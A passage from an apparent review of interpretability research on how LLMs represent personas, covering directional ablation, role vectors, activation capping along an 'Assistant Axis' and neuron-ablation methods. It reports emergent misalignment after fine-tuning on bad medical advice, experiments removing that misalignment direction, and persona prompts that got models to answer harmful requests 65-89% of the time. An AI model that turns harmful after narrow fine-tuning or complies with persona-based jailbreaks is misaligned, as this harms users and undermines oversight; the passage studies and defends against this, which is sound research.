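The methods so far all produce a list of neurons, dimensions or weights. A rival view is that a persona is a direction in the residual stream, a fixed pattern of changes across all of its dimensions. If so, a role prompt would shift thousands of dimensions slightly, and no short list could capture the persona. Steering with a full-width vector already relies on this idea. Directional ablation does the reverse, removing the direction from the model's activity and leaving the rest in place.

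### How to remove a direction

Let r be a vector of length 1 that points along the persona direction. The product h · r measures how far the residual stream h extends along it. To remove the direction, researchers subtract that component, the projection of h onto r:

new h = h − (h · r) r

The new state has a reading of zero along r, and everything perpendicular to r stays the same.

A made-up residual stream with two dimensions shows how removing a direction differs from zeroing single coordinates. Suppose the persona direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), carries the topic of the question. Without a role prompt, the state is (4, −3), which is 5 units of topic and no persona. The role prompt adds 2 units of persona, or (1.2, 1.6), so the state becomes (5.2, −1.4).

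| Intervention | State | Persona reading | Topic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5.2, −1.4) | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Remove the persona direction | (4.0, −3.0) | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| Zero the first coordinate | (0.0, −1.4) | −1.12 | 0.84 |
| Zero the second coordinate | (5.2, 0.0) | 3.12 | 4.16 |

The second coordinate changed more under the role prompt, so a method that ranks units by how much they change would select it. Zeroing it strengthens the persona and loses some of the topic. Removing the direction exactly restores the state the model had without a role.

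Zeroing a coordinate is a directional ablation with r along one of the axes, so the two methods differ in which directions they remove and how many. Zeroing 5% of the residual dimensions in Llama 3 8B removes 205 directions per layer, whereas a projection removes one.

The example is unrealistically favourable to projection. Its persona reading was zero without a role, but in a real model the reading might be 3 without the role and 5 with it. Removing the direction would then reduce the reading to 0, well below the neutral value of 3. Real topic and persona directions may also overlap, in which case removing one removes part of the other.

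### Twenty-nine role vectors

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, built vectors for 29 roles, mostly occupations such as economist or surgeon, and tested both adding and removing them. For each role, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 128 short requests that such a person might make. The team compared them with 128 general requests:

role vector = average activity on the role's requests − average activity on general requests

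In this procedure, the model reads questions a chemist might ask but never takes on a role itself, so the vector may represent chemistry as a subject more than the chemist as a persona.

The tests used seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 2,457 MMLU questions in eight fields. For each role, the team tried the vectors from many layers and token positions, and kept the one that most improved accuracy in the role's own field. Removing the vector also had to lower that accuracy or leave it unchanged. The reported total of 213 million inferences works out to about 430 settings per role in each model. Because the team chose and tested the vectors on the same questions, luck probably accounts for some of the gains.

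The gains were small in absolute terms. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the mathematician vector raised accuracy in mathematics from 24% to 30%, a relative gain of 25%. The electronics technician vector produced the same gain. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%. The doctor vector raised accuracy in medicine from 62% to 65% at a strength of 1 and had no effect at a strength of 3.

Potertì and colleagues also checked whether each vector represented its role. They added the vector while asking the model what a meaningless symbol stood for, and Claude judged whether the reply was related to the role. Only 16% of the vectors that improved accuracy passed this test.

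Removing the vectors had much larger effects. These are the relative changes in Qwen-7B-Chat's accuracy for the five medical roles:

| Vector removed | Medicine | Economics | Law | Politics | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | −3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −1.3% | −3.0% |
| Nurse | −8.1% | 0.0% | −9.3% | −9.0% | −12.1% |
| Surgeon | −12.9% | −8.2% | −9.3% | −12.8% | −9.1% |
| Doctor | −25.8% | −18.4% | −22.2% | −21.8% | −19.7% |
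| Dentist | −59.7% | −53.1% | −50.0% | −66.7% | −59.1% |

Removing the dentist vector brought the model down to about the level of guessing in every column, whereas the losses should be concentrated in medicine if these vectors carried medical expertise. "Doctor" and "physician" mean nearly the same thing, yet removing one vector did eight times as much damage in medicine as removing the other. The losses in a role's own field are not independent evidence either, because the selection rule had already excluded any vector whose removal improved that field.

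These figures come from a February 2025 preprint, which a published version has since superseded. They still show that removing a single direction can do as much harm as removing badly chosen units if the direction includes something needed to answer every question.

### Vectors from the model in character

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built their vectors from the model's own answers in a role. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B six roles, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier. In each role, the models answered the same 90 questions, 15 from that role's field and 75 from the other roles' fields. For each question, they subtracted the model's activity under its default prompt from its activity in the role, which largely cancels out the subject matter.

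The resulting directions were stable. In 30 separate runs with Qwen at a sampling temperature of 1, vectors for the same role had cosine similarities of at least 0.915. The directions for the mergers lawyer and the law professor were still about 50 degrees apart, even though the two roles share a field.

To test the vectors, the team added them to a model with no role prompt and had another model judge the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and fully in character. In Qwen, steering raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, while a random vector of the same size made no clear difference. A judge model that had to pick one of the six roles identified the intended one in 36.9% of the steered answers, compared with 17.0% without steering. This is good evidence that the vectors steer the model toward particular roles and don't just change its style in general.

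Llama's vectors were just as stable but had little effect. The best gain was 7 points, and two of the three temperature settings showed no clear gain. A language vector built in the same way switched Qwen's answers to French but failed in Llama, so the weakness is not specific to roles. As with the personality probes of Harada and Hamada, a clear internal representation did not guarantee control over the output.

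Between 36% and 84% of each role vector's squared length lay along a single direction that all six roles shared. A share of 64%, for example, corresponds to a cosine of 0.8 with that direction. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered Qwen with the shared and role-specific parts separately. The role-specific part raised the success rate by 16.9 points and the shared part by 4.4, compared with 22.8 for the whole vector.

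Removing a whole lawyer vector would also remove much of what the model uses to play a professor or a cashier, so it could not show that the lawyer persona is separate. Removing only the role-specific part from a model prompted to play a lawyer would be a fairer test, but the study only tested adding vectors. Its results show that a direction can produce a role, but they don't show whether the role depends on that direction.

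### The misalignment persona

Stronger evidence comes from removing a persona that a model acquired through training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some attribute it to a misaligned persona that already exists in the model. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) looked for this persona's direction in Qwen2.5-32B.

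They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and collected 800 answers to eight open-ended questions. Another model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The persona direction is the average activity on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. They then removed it while the model answered:

| Direction removed | Coherent, misaligned answers |
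|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The model's own, in one band of layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own, in every layer | 3.1% |
| A matched random direction | about 22% |

Removing the direction in one band of layers gives a necessity score of 1 − 9.8/21.4, or 0.54, with about as many coherent answers as in the random control. Removing it in every layer lowers the share of misaligned answers further, to 3.1%, but also makes more answers incoherent. Incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, so part of that drop may come from damage to the model rather than better behaviour.

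Removing a random direction is often a weak control. In a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of only 1/5,120 of the state's squared length, so removing it changes very little unless researchers match the size of the intervention. Drake and Eberstadt used a matched control and added a more demanding one. They removed from the medical model the misalignment direction of a model trained on insecure code, and the medical model stayed misaligned. This test resembles cross-role masking, and its result is selective because the medical model depended on its own direction and not on a related one.

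This result is only half of a double dissociation. The reverse test would remove each direction from a model trained on insecure code, but the fully fine-tuned version of that model gave almost no misaligned answers to begin with. Answers to the eight test questions were also used to define the medical direction, so removing it could look more effective than it would be on new questions.

The team built another direction in the original model, before any fine-tuning, without using data on emergent misalignment. Adding it to the original model made 11.5% of the answers misaligned. But removing it from the medical model did not help. In one run, 27.3% of the answers were misaligned after the team removed it, compared with 10.1% after they removed the model's own direction. Removing it in every layer made the answers incoherent. This direction can produce misalignment, but there is no evidence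 that the medical model's misalignment depends on it.

The misalignment persona also does not appear to be a single direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for dimensions that vary together in all kinds of text, the cosine similarity was 0.27 between the medical and code directions and 0.03 to 0.12 between the other pairs. Directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt describe the persona as a partly shared subspace, a group of related directions, which fits the fact that removing one direction left some misaligned answers.

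Removing a direction from a finished model is also different from preventing the persona from forming during training. When the team steered the model away from the misalignment direction during training on medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%, while matched random steering did not increase it. The model apparently learned another way to produce the same behaviour.

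### Limiting drift from the default persona

Even without a role prompt, a chat model has a persona, because developers train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Role experiments usually treat this default as neutral. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where it sits among other personas and tested a way to keep a model close to it.

They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different prompts, or 1,200 answers in all. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the answers that were sufficiently in character, which gave a vector for each role. The main direction of variation between these vectors ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant near the professional end. The Assistant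 Axis is a simple difference:

v = average activity as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

Models drifted along this axis without anyone asking them to play a role. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing and moved away when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

The researchers limited this drift with activation capping, which adjusts the state only when its reading on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

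new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the reading becomes 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping avoids one problem with ablation because it moves low readings to a typical value instead of an arbitrary zero. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded readings, close to the default assistant's average.

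The main test used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with a persona likely to comply. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of them. Capping eight layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama reduced the rate by nearly 60%, so a rate of 80% would fall to about 32%. Lu and colleagues also tested general ability with 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 questions from MMLU Pro, 1,000 from GSM8K and 171 from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. They report no loss of performance and slight gains in some scores.

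These ability tests are better than those in most of the role experiments, but the researchers also used them to choose the layers and the threshold, so the finding of no loss may be slightly optimistic. None of the four tests measures harmless role-play. Capping might have the side effect of making a model worse at playing a pirate, for example.

The axis measures distance from the assistant but does not identify a particular persona. "Angel" and "demon" prompts moved Qwen about equally far from the default, but the model was more likely to answer harmful questions after the demon prompt. Capping a single direction can limit many personas at once, which is useful for safety but nearly the opposite of isolating one persona.

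### Where persona information sits

An ablation can also fail because it acts in the wrong place. Poonia and Jain traced how a persona reaches the answer by swapping activity between runs. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers, prompts that differed by a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student", and had it answer more than 14,000 MMLU questions. They kept the questions that only the first persona got right. Then they ran the second persona again, replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward block with its output from the first persona's run, and measured how far the model moved towards the right answer:

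effect = change in the right option's score − average change over all four options' scores

Subtracting the average matters because a swap might raise all four options equally without making the right one any more likely. If the right option rises by 0.6 and the average by 0.2, the effect is 0.4.

Swaps had the largest effects in feed-forward layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. In the first feed-forward layer, replacing the activity at the persona word alone worked almost as well as replacing it at every token. From the second layer on, swapping at that word alone had much less effect. This is the evidence for Poonia and Jain's two-stage account, in which early layers add information at the persona word and later attention layers use it. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* describes a similar pattern in models that rank search results, where role information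 is mostly in the early layers and interacts with the task instructions in the middle ones.

Poonia and Jain traced a small effect. The good student alone was right on 272 questions and the bad student alone on 245, a net difference of 27. The swaps also replaced whole blocks, so they cannot show which neurons or directions inside a block mattered. Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results, but Qwen2.5 1.5B also had strong effects in its first attention layer and its 18th feed-forward layer, so the exact layers are not the same in every model.

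Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, seem to find the opposite. They gave Llama 3 8B and two other 32-layer models statements that did or did not fit 14 personas, such as an extravert, a political conservative or a utilitarian. The two groups were furthest apart in the final third of the layers, measured at the last token of each statement. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the groups grew from 0.4 in layer 1 to 27.6 in layer 31.

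Much of that growth probably occurs because the numbers in the residual stream get larger as more layers add to it. The silhouette score, which does not depend on scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79, so the groups were already fairly distinct near the start.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Poonia and Jain found where changing the activity changes the answer, while Cintas and colleagues found where the difference is easiest to see. Information can enter at an early token, move through attention, and be most visible at the last token, well after the layers where changing the activity most affects the answer. Cintas and colleagues did not intervene on the model, and they describe their findings as correlations. They also gave their models statements about personas rather than having the models play those personas.

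Cintas and colleagues also searched Llama 3's last layer for the residual dimensions that best distinguished each persona's statements. Of the 4,096 dimensions, 719 were selected for all five ethical views, while only 15 to 57 were unique to any one view. The four political personas shared 386 dimensions and had 84 to 227 of their own. We would expect this much overlap if personas are directions that use many of the same dimensions. It is hard to reconcile with a separate set of dimensions for each persona, though a different cutoff would change the counts.

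### Directions compared with units

The misalignment experiment is better controlled than the ablations of role-sensitive units. It had a matched random control, a cross-direction test that showed selectivity, and a count of coherent answers. But nobody has removed a direction and zeroed a list of units for the same persona in the same model. The cleaner result may be due to the persona rather than the method, since fine-tuning on thousands of harmful answers could produce a more concentrated change than a one-line role prompt does.

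Finding a direction that controls a behavior does not rule out a short list of units that also controls it. A direction can have most of its length in a few dimensions, and Huang and colleagues' sparse expert vector controlled abstention with only 20 dimensions per layer. Directions also depend on how researchers build them, just as lists of neurons do. Drake and Eberstadt built two vectors that could each plausibly represent misalignment, but the medical model depended on only one of them.

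The role vectors share a large component, which also makes it more likely that Liang and colleagues' lists of units for medical students and residents overlapped heavily. That overlap would explain why swapping the lists made no clear difference. Subtracting the shared direction before choosing the units would make role-specific ones more likely to be selected.

To compare the two methods directly, researchers could have a model play a lawyer. They would remove the role-specific lawyer direction in one run and zero the most lawyer-sensitive dimensions in another, at the same layers and tokens. They would adjust both interventions until the answers sounded equally unlike a lawyer's, then test the model's arithmetic and its ability to play a professor. If personas are directions, removing the direction should damage both abilities less than zeroing the dimensions does.

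## What the experiments share and where they differ

Nearly all of the experiments compare a model's activity under two conditions, pick out the parts that differ most, and then change them. The experiments differ in almost everything else, including what counts as a part and how the researchers judged the result. The tables below compare eight of them, first by design and then by result. The figures for the 29 occupational role vectors come from the preprint and may differ from those in the published version, *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025).

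| Study and persona | Unit | Contrast used to find it | Intervention | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, doctors of different rank | Residual dimension | Role prompt and neutral prompt | Zero the top 5% in four layers | Exam accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues, expert and non-expert | Residual dimension | Expert prompt and non-expert prompt | Add, subtract or zero the top 0.5% | Abstention and accuracy |
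| Deng and colleagues, Big Five (NPTI) | MLP neuron | High pole and low pole | Boost one pole's neurons and silence the other's | Judge's rating of the trait |
| Zheng and colleagues, Big Five (DPN-LE) | MLP neuron | High pole and low pole | Add or subtract the difference | Judge's rating of the trait |
| Ye et al., personality types and other personas | Weight | Text for one persona, or for two opposite ones | Delete the other weights, often 60% of the total | Questionnaires and multiple choice |
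| Harada and Hamada, Big Five as concepts | MLP neuron | Statements about one trait and about the other four | Clamp high or low | Probe's reading and model's answer |
| Potertì and colleagues, 29 roles | Direction | A role's requests and general requests | Add or remove | Exam accuracy by field |
| Drake and Eberstadt, misalignment persona | Direction | Misaligned answers and aligned answers | Remove | Share of misaligned answers |

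| Study | Controls | Effect on the persona | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Random units; another role's units | Not measured | About 5 points lost on the exam, whatever the role |
| Huang and colleagues | Other vectors for steering; none for zeroing | Zeroing halved the gap in abstention | Zeroing cost 2.4 points on MMLU |
| Deng and colleagues | No random neurons | Trait score of 9.4 out of 10, up from about 6 | Up to 7 points lost, but far more in a re-test |
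| Zheng and colleagues | No random neurons | Trait score of 9.1 at the best strengths | Average losses of 5 to 10 points on GSM8K at a lower strength |
| Ye et al. | No random or neutral masks | 12 of 16 personality types matched | Up to 2.2 points lost |
| Harada and Hamada | No random neurons | Answer changed in about half of trials at best | Not reported |
| Potertì and colleagues | Questions from other fields | Not measured after removal | Relative losses of 0% to 67% for medical roles in one model |
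| Drake and Eberstadt | Matched random direction; a related model's direction | Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8% | Answers about as coherent as in the random control |

Only two teams, Liang et al. and Drake and Eberstadt, compared a removal with both a random control and the removal of a related persona's units or direction. Of the two, only Drake and Eberstadt measured the persona itself.

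### Why the medical and expert results seem to conflict

Liang and colleagues found no units specific to a doctor's rank, while Huang and colleagues found about 20 dimensions per layer that could override the difference between an expert and a non-expert. Differences in the roles they compared and the outcomes they measured explain most of this discrepancy. The type of unit can't explain it, because both teams set residual dimensions to zero.

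Huang and colleagues compared two roles with each other, and those roles call for opposite behaviour on what the study measured, since an "honest non anatomy expert" has a reason to decline an exam question. Liang and colleagues compared each rank, such as medical student or resident, with no role at all. Both of these ranks have a reason to attempt the question, and comparing each with no role tends to pick out whatever the ranks have in common.

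Accuracy on a forced-choice exam would have hidden the effect of the expert role in Huang and colleagues' experiment too. Llama 3 8B's accuracy in college medicine on ordinary MMLU differed by only half a point between the two roles, so if the team had measured nothing else, they would have reported that the role made no difference. If the medical exams had offered "I am not sure" as an option, the model might have chosen it more often as a student than as a senior doctor. Where the two teams measured the same thing, they agree that a more expert title adds no knowledge.

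Hu and colleagues show that the measured effect of an expert role depends on the outcome chosen. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers out of ten, long expert prompts raised scores in five of eight categories, including a 0.65 gain in information extraction. The same kind of prompt lowered the coding score by 0.65 and the humanities score by 0.20. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, by 17.7%. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes could conclude that expert roles help, harm or do very little.

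The findings also conflict less once we separate units that influence behavior from units that are specific to a role. Huang and colleagues showed that their units influence abstention, but the same vector worked on a "student" and a "person", so it may have little to do with expertise. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) found neurons that respond to ambiguous questions without using a role prompt to find them, and could switch a model from answering to abstaining by manipulating those neurons.

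The signal may be broader than abstention. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a steering vector built only from question-answering tests. Adding it raised abstention to 88–98% on questions that were subjective, ambiguous or about recent facts. On small talk, where there is no reason to abstain, it raised the rate from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help", but with the vector it replied that there was no prior conversation or context.

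Huang and colleagues built a different vector, but this one suggests that theirs may act on a general tendency to withhold answers. Both teams could then be right if no units belong to one role but some that every role uses have a large effect on behaviour.

The strength of the intervention accounts for some of the remaining difference. Huang and colleagues got their largest effect by adding four times the average difference between the roles, while zeroing the same dimensions closed only half the gap. Liang and colleagues used only zeroing. A fair comparison would apply the expert method to the medical roles. It would contrast a student directly with a chief physician, add an "I am not sure" option, and try both zeroing and steering.

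### Layers and token positions

The experiments also point to different parts of the network:

| Study | Model | Layers | Tokens measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Mainly 1 to 25 | Average over all tokens |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 11 to 19 | Last token of the prompt |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 12 to 31 | Last token of the prompt |
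| Harada and Hamada | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 6 to 11 and 16 to 19 | Last token of the prompt |
| Poonia and Jain | Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | Feed-forward 1 to 3, attention 9 to 11 | Persona word first, later tokens afterwards |
| Cintas and colleagues | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Final third | Last token of a statement |

Token position probably explains much of the disagreement. The last token of a prompt can get information about the role only through attention, so a role difference takes some layers to build up there. An average over all tokens includes the words of the role prompt, which differ from those of the neutral prompt even before the first layer. If the role description takes up 50 of 200 tokens, it contributes a quarter of the average. The early differences that Liang and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect the text of the prompts rather than the model's response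 to it.

*Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) describes a method that also averages over tokens but leaves out punctuation, common function words and the marker that begins every input. These tokens are frequent in role prompts and carry little meaning, so including them could make a vector depend on spurious patterns. Liang and colleagues don't describe excluding such tokens. The steering method also uses five differently worded prompts for each role, which makes it less likely to pick up the wording of any one.

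The type of unit explains less of the difference between the experiments. Zheng and colleagues and Harada and Hamada both recorded MLP neurons at the last token of a prompt in the same model, but concentrated on different layers. Zheng and colleagues chose layers from 12 onwards because the activity for high-pole and low-pole descriptions formed separate clusters there, whereas Harada and Hamada looked for neurons that distinguished questionnaire statements about one trait from statements about the others.

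What a layer number means depends on whether an experiment examines the residual stream or MLP neurons. The residual stream accumulates the output of every layer, so a role difference found there after layer 19 may have arisen in layer 3. An MLP neuron in layer 19 computes its activity in that layer, but its input is the residual stream accumulated up to that point.

For the medical ablation, Liang and colleagues silenced units in the four layers with the largest average difference, but they don't say which layers those were. Values in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, so this rule probably favours later layers. In their Jensen–Shannon comparison, however, the roles differed most clearly in the early and middle layers. They describe that comparison as a basis for choosing layers, but it doesn't appear in the selection formula. They may therefore have silenced units in layers where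 the roles hardly differed by the Jensen–Shannon measure.

### Selective effects in other fields

Experiments on grammar, culture and reasoning show what a convincing ablation result looks like. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) looked for MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B that affect the part of speech of the next word. It used only unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus where the next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

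For each sentence, they estimated every neuron's contribution by raising its activity from zero to its actual value in ten steps and adding up the effects on the prediction. In each layer, they kept the 100 neurons that most often ranked among the top contributors for each class. A chi-squared test then removed those that showed no clear preference for any class. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. The team silenced them and counted how often the predicted word changed class:

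| Original class of the next word | Selected neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.9% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

No reported persona ablation shows a gap this large between selected and random units. But the researchers appear to have silenced the neurons for all four classes together, so the result can't show that silencing the verb neurons alone would leave noun prediction intact. They also didn't test the model's other abilities, so the change in the next word's class might come from general damage to the model.

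The random control is also weak, because the selected neurons all have a strong influence on the output and most random neurons do not. A stricter control would silence equally influential neurons with no preference for a word class. The researchers already had such neurons, since the chi-squared test removed 105 of the 202 candidates in the last layer.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, ran the cross-condition test that the grammar experiment lacks. They studied six cultures, each with an associated language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each MLP neuron, they measured how often it fired on text from each culture, turned those rates into shares that add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

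share for one culture = firing rate for that culture ÷ sum of all six firing rates

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

Here each p is one culture's share. A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens in Danish text and 2% in text from each of the other five cultures has a share of 0.75 for Danish and 0.05 for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.96. A neuron that fires equally often for all six has the maximum entropy, 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. To separate culture from language, they then removed any that were also selective for the culture's language in Wikipedia articles. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

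Silencing a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on text from that culture, with minimal effect on text from other cultures. Silencing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. The pattern held in all four models tested, with minor variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing only the culture neurons that were not language-selective produced about 76% of the effect of silencing all the culture neurons.

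The entropy method would suit personas well because it compares all the conditions at once. It would exclude a unit that responded to every medical job title, since that unit would have high entropy, whereas comparing each role with a neutral prompt would keep it.

The culture result still has a weakness that persona researchers would need to avoid. Each culture had its own mix of datasets, so some neurons may respond to a dataset's format or subject rather than to the culture, and the test text came from the same collection. Perplexity also measures only how well the model predicts the text, not whether it still expresses a culture's values or manners when it writes.

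*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for emotions in models that process speech. Silencing the neurons sensitive to one emotion impaired recognition of that emotion and largely spared recognition of the others. However, recognising anger in a voice is different from sounding angry, just as classifying a statement about extraversion is different from being outgoing.

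The 46-task experiment by Han and colleagues sets the highest standard, partly because of how they chose their neurons. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which need different verbs. Both versions had to have the same number of tokens. They then scored each neuron:

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

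The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity moves the model towards the right answer. Suppose one neuron differs in activity by 2.0 between the two versions and has a gradient of 0.01, while another differs by 0.3 and has a gradient of 0.5. Their attributions are 0.02 and 0.15. Ranking by difference in activity would select the first neuron, although it hardly affects the answer.

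Most of the role experiments rank neurons by activity alone. The introduction to the medical paper mentions a score based on activations and gradients, but the formulas that Liang and colleagues give contain no gradient. Adding one would require a number that represents the persona, since a persona has no single right answer. That number could be how much more likely the model is to give an in-character reply than an out-of-character reply to the same question.

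Han and colleagues took the neurons that mattered most for one task and disrupted them while the model did a different task. These are the average falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Area the neurons came from | Other tasks in the same area | Tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

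The difference was statistically significant in every area except social reasoning, which may be the closest of the four to playing a role. The models' writing also showed the separation. Disrupting the language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning, while disrupting the physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences.

Tasks in the same area also share vocabulary, so the neurons might have tracked subject matter instead of reasoning. To check this, the team repeated the neuron analysis with GPT-2, an older model that can represent the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from the other areas but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Lists of persona neurons need a similar check, because "doctor" neurons could simply be neurons for medical words.

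### How an ablation can mislead

A neuron that contributes to a persona may also have other functions, and silencing it would then harm both. Zheng and colleagues argue that many personality neurons are multifunctional, partly because the high-pole and low-pole clusters overlap in their two-dimensional plots. But each point in those plots represents a prompt, so the overlap shows that some prompts for opposite poles produced similar activity, not what any individual neuron does.

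Han and colleagues provide better evidence that neurons have several functions. In Qwen2.5-32B, they varied the share of top-ranked neurons that they disrupted:

| Share disrupted | Fall in the same area | Fall in other areas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The highest-ranked neurons are fairly specialised, and those further down the list increasingly serve other tasks. At the 5% cutoff, the lists for tasks in different areas had an average Jaccard overlap of 10.2%, while random sets of that size would overlap by less than 3%. If a 5% cutoff produces overlapping lists even for grammar and physics, it could easily hide a difference between a student and a resident. Liang and colleagues silenced 5% of the dimensions in each chosen layer, and NPTI edits about 9% of all MLP neurons. Those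 methods rank units differently, so the figures don't carry over exactly, but a shorter list would make a real separation easier to detect.

Other parts of the network can also compensate for a loss, which makes the silenced units look less important than they are. Some of this compensation happens because each block rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, with values of 3 and 4, and both push the model towards answering like an expert. The vector's length is 5, so scaling it to a length of 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8, a total push of 1.4. Zeroing the second dimension leaves a vector of length 3, which rescales to 1.0 and 0. The total push falls by only 0.4, although the silenced dimension was contributing 0.8.

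In a real stream with thousands of dimensions, rescaling matters much less unless the silenced dimensions are unusually large. A more important form of compensation occurs when several units carry the same information, and Han and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they gave the formal-reasoning neurons their values from the alternative problem, accuracy on other formal tasks in Qwen2.5-32B fell by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points for average values and 6.2 for zero. The alternative values supply wrong information, whereas an average or a zero mostly just removes information. Missing information reduces accuracy much less than wrong information does, probably in part because the model can get some of what is missing from other neurons.

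A small effect from zeroing is therefore weak evidence that a role doesn't depend on the silenced units. The half of the abstention gap that remained in the expert experiment, for example, could reflect units that Huang and colleagues missed or backups that do the same job. Activation patching between the two roles would be a stronger test, because any backup would then have to overcome a contrary signal.

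Zero can also be a value that the unit never takes. Suppose a residual dimension normally stays between 4 and 6, averaging 5.0 under a neutral prompt and 5.5 under a doctor prompt. Setting it to zero from 5.5 moves it 11 times as far as the doctor prompt did, and any damage this causes might have nothing to do with doctors. Han and colleagues avoided zeroing in their main experiment for this reason.

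The problem is probably worse for residual dimensions than for MLP neurons. In models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, MLP neurons usually have values close to zero, so zeroing them often leaves them in an ordinary state. When Han and colleagues compared zeroing neurons with replacing their values with an average, the accuracy drops within an area differed by at most 2.3 points, and neither method was consistently more damaging. We can't assume the same for the residual stream, where a few dimensions hold large constants that the model depends on. Both main experiments that zeroed role-sensitive units did so in the residual stream, and neither tried using an average instead.

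### How close the persona studies come

By the standard of these experiments, removing a persona's units should weaken that persona more than removing matched random units does, without harming other personas or general ability. None of the persona studies shows all of this.

Drake and Eberstadt come closest. Their misalignment direction passed both a matched random control and a comparison with a related model's direction, but they report no reverse test. Checking whether answers are coherent is also a weaker test of general ability than asking arithmetic or factual questions. Their persona came from fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to one produced by a prompt.

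Among the experiments with prompted roles, the medical one has the best controls but the least suitable outcome measure. Liang and colleagues silenced random units and swapped the units of two roles, as a test of selectivity requires. But they measured only exam accuracy, which the roles had barely changed, so it could hardly show whether ablation removed a role's effect.

Huang and colleagues chose an outcome that the roles strongly affect, and zeroing the units changed it with little loss on MMLU. But they didn't compare this with zeroing random units, and their steering vector also affected other roles, which is evidence against a role-specific effect. Potertì and colleagues did test whether removing a role vector also harmed performance in other fields, and for several medical roles it clearly did.

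The two Big Five methods improve on the medical experiment by measuring the persona directly in the model's writing and by testing general ability. But their controls fall short, since neither team edited random neurons or scored the traits it wasn't trying to change. The teams also didn't test silencing alone, so their results don't show that a trait depends on the chosen neurons.

The pruning experiments have a similar gap. Ye et al. have no masks from neutral text for comparison. Kim and colleagues do, but they didn't apply one persona's mask while the model played another. Harada and Hamada's experiment is harder to place on this scale because their model classified personality statements rather than playing a personality.

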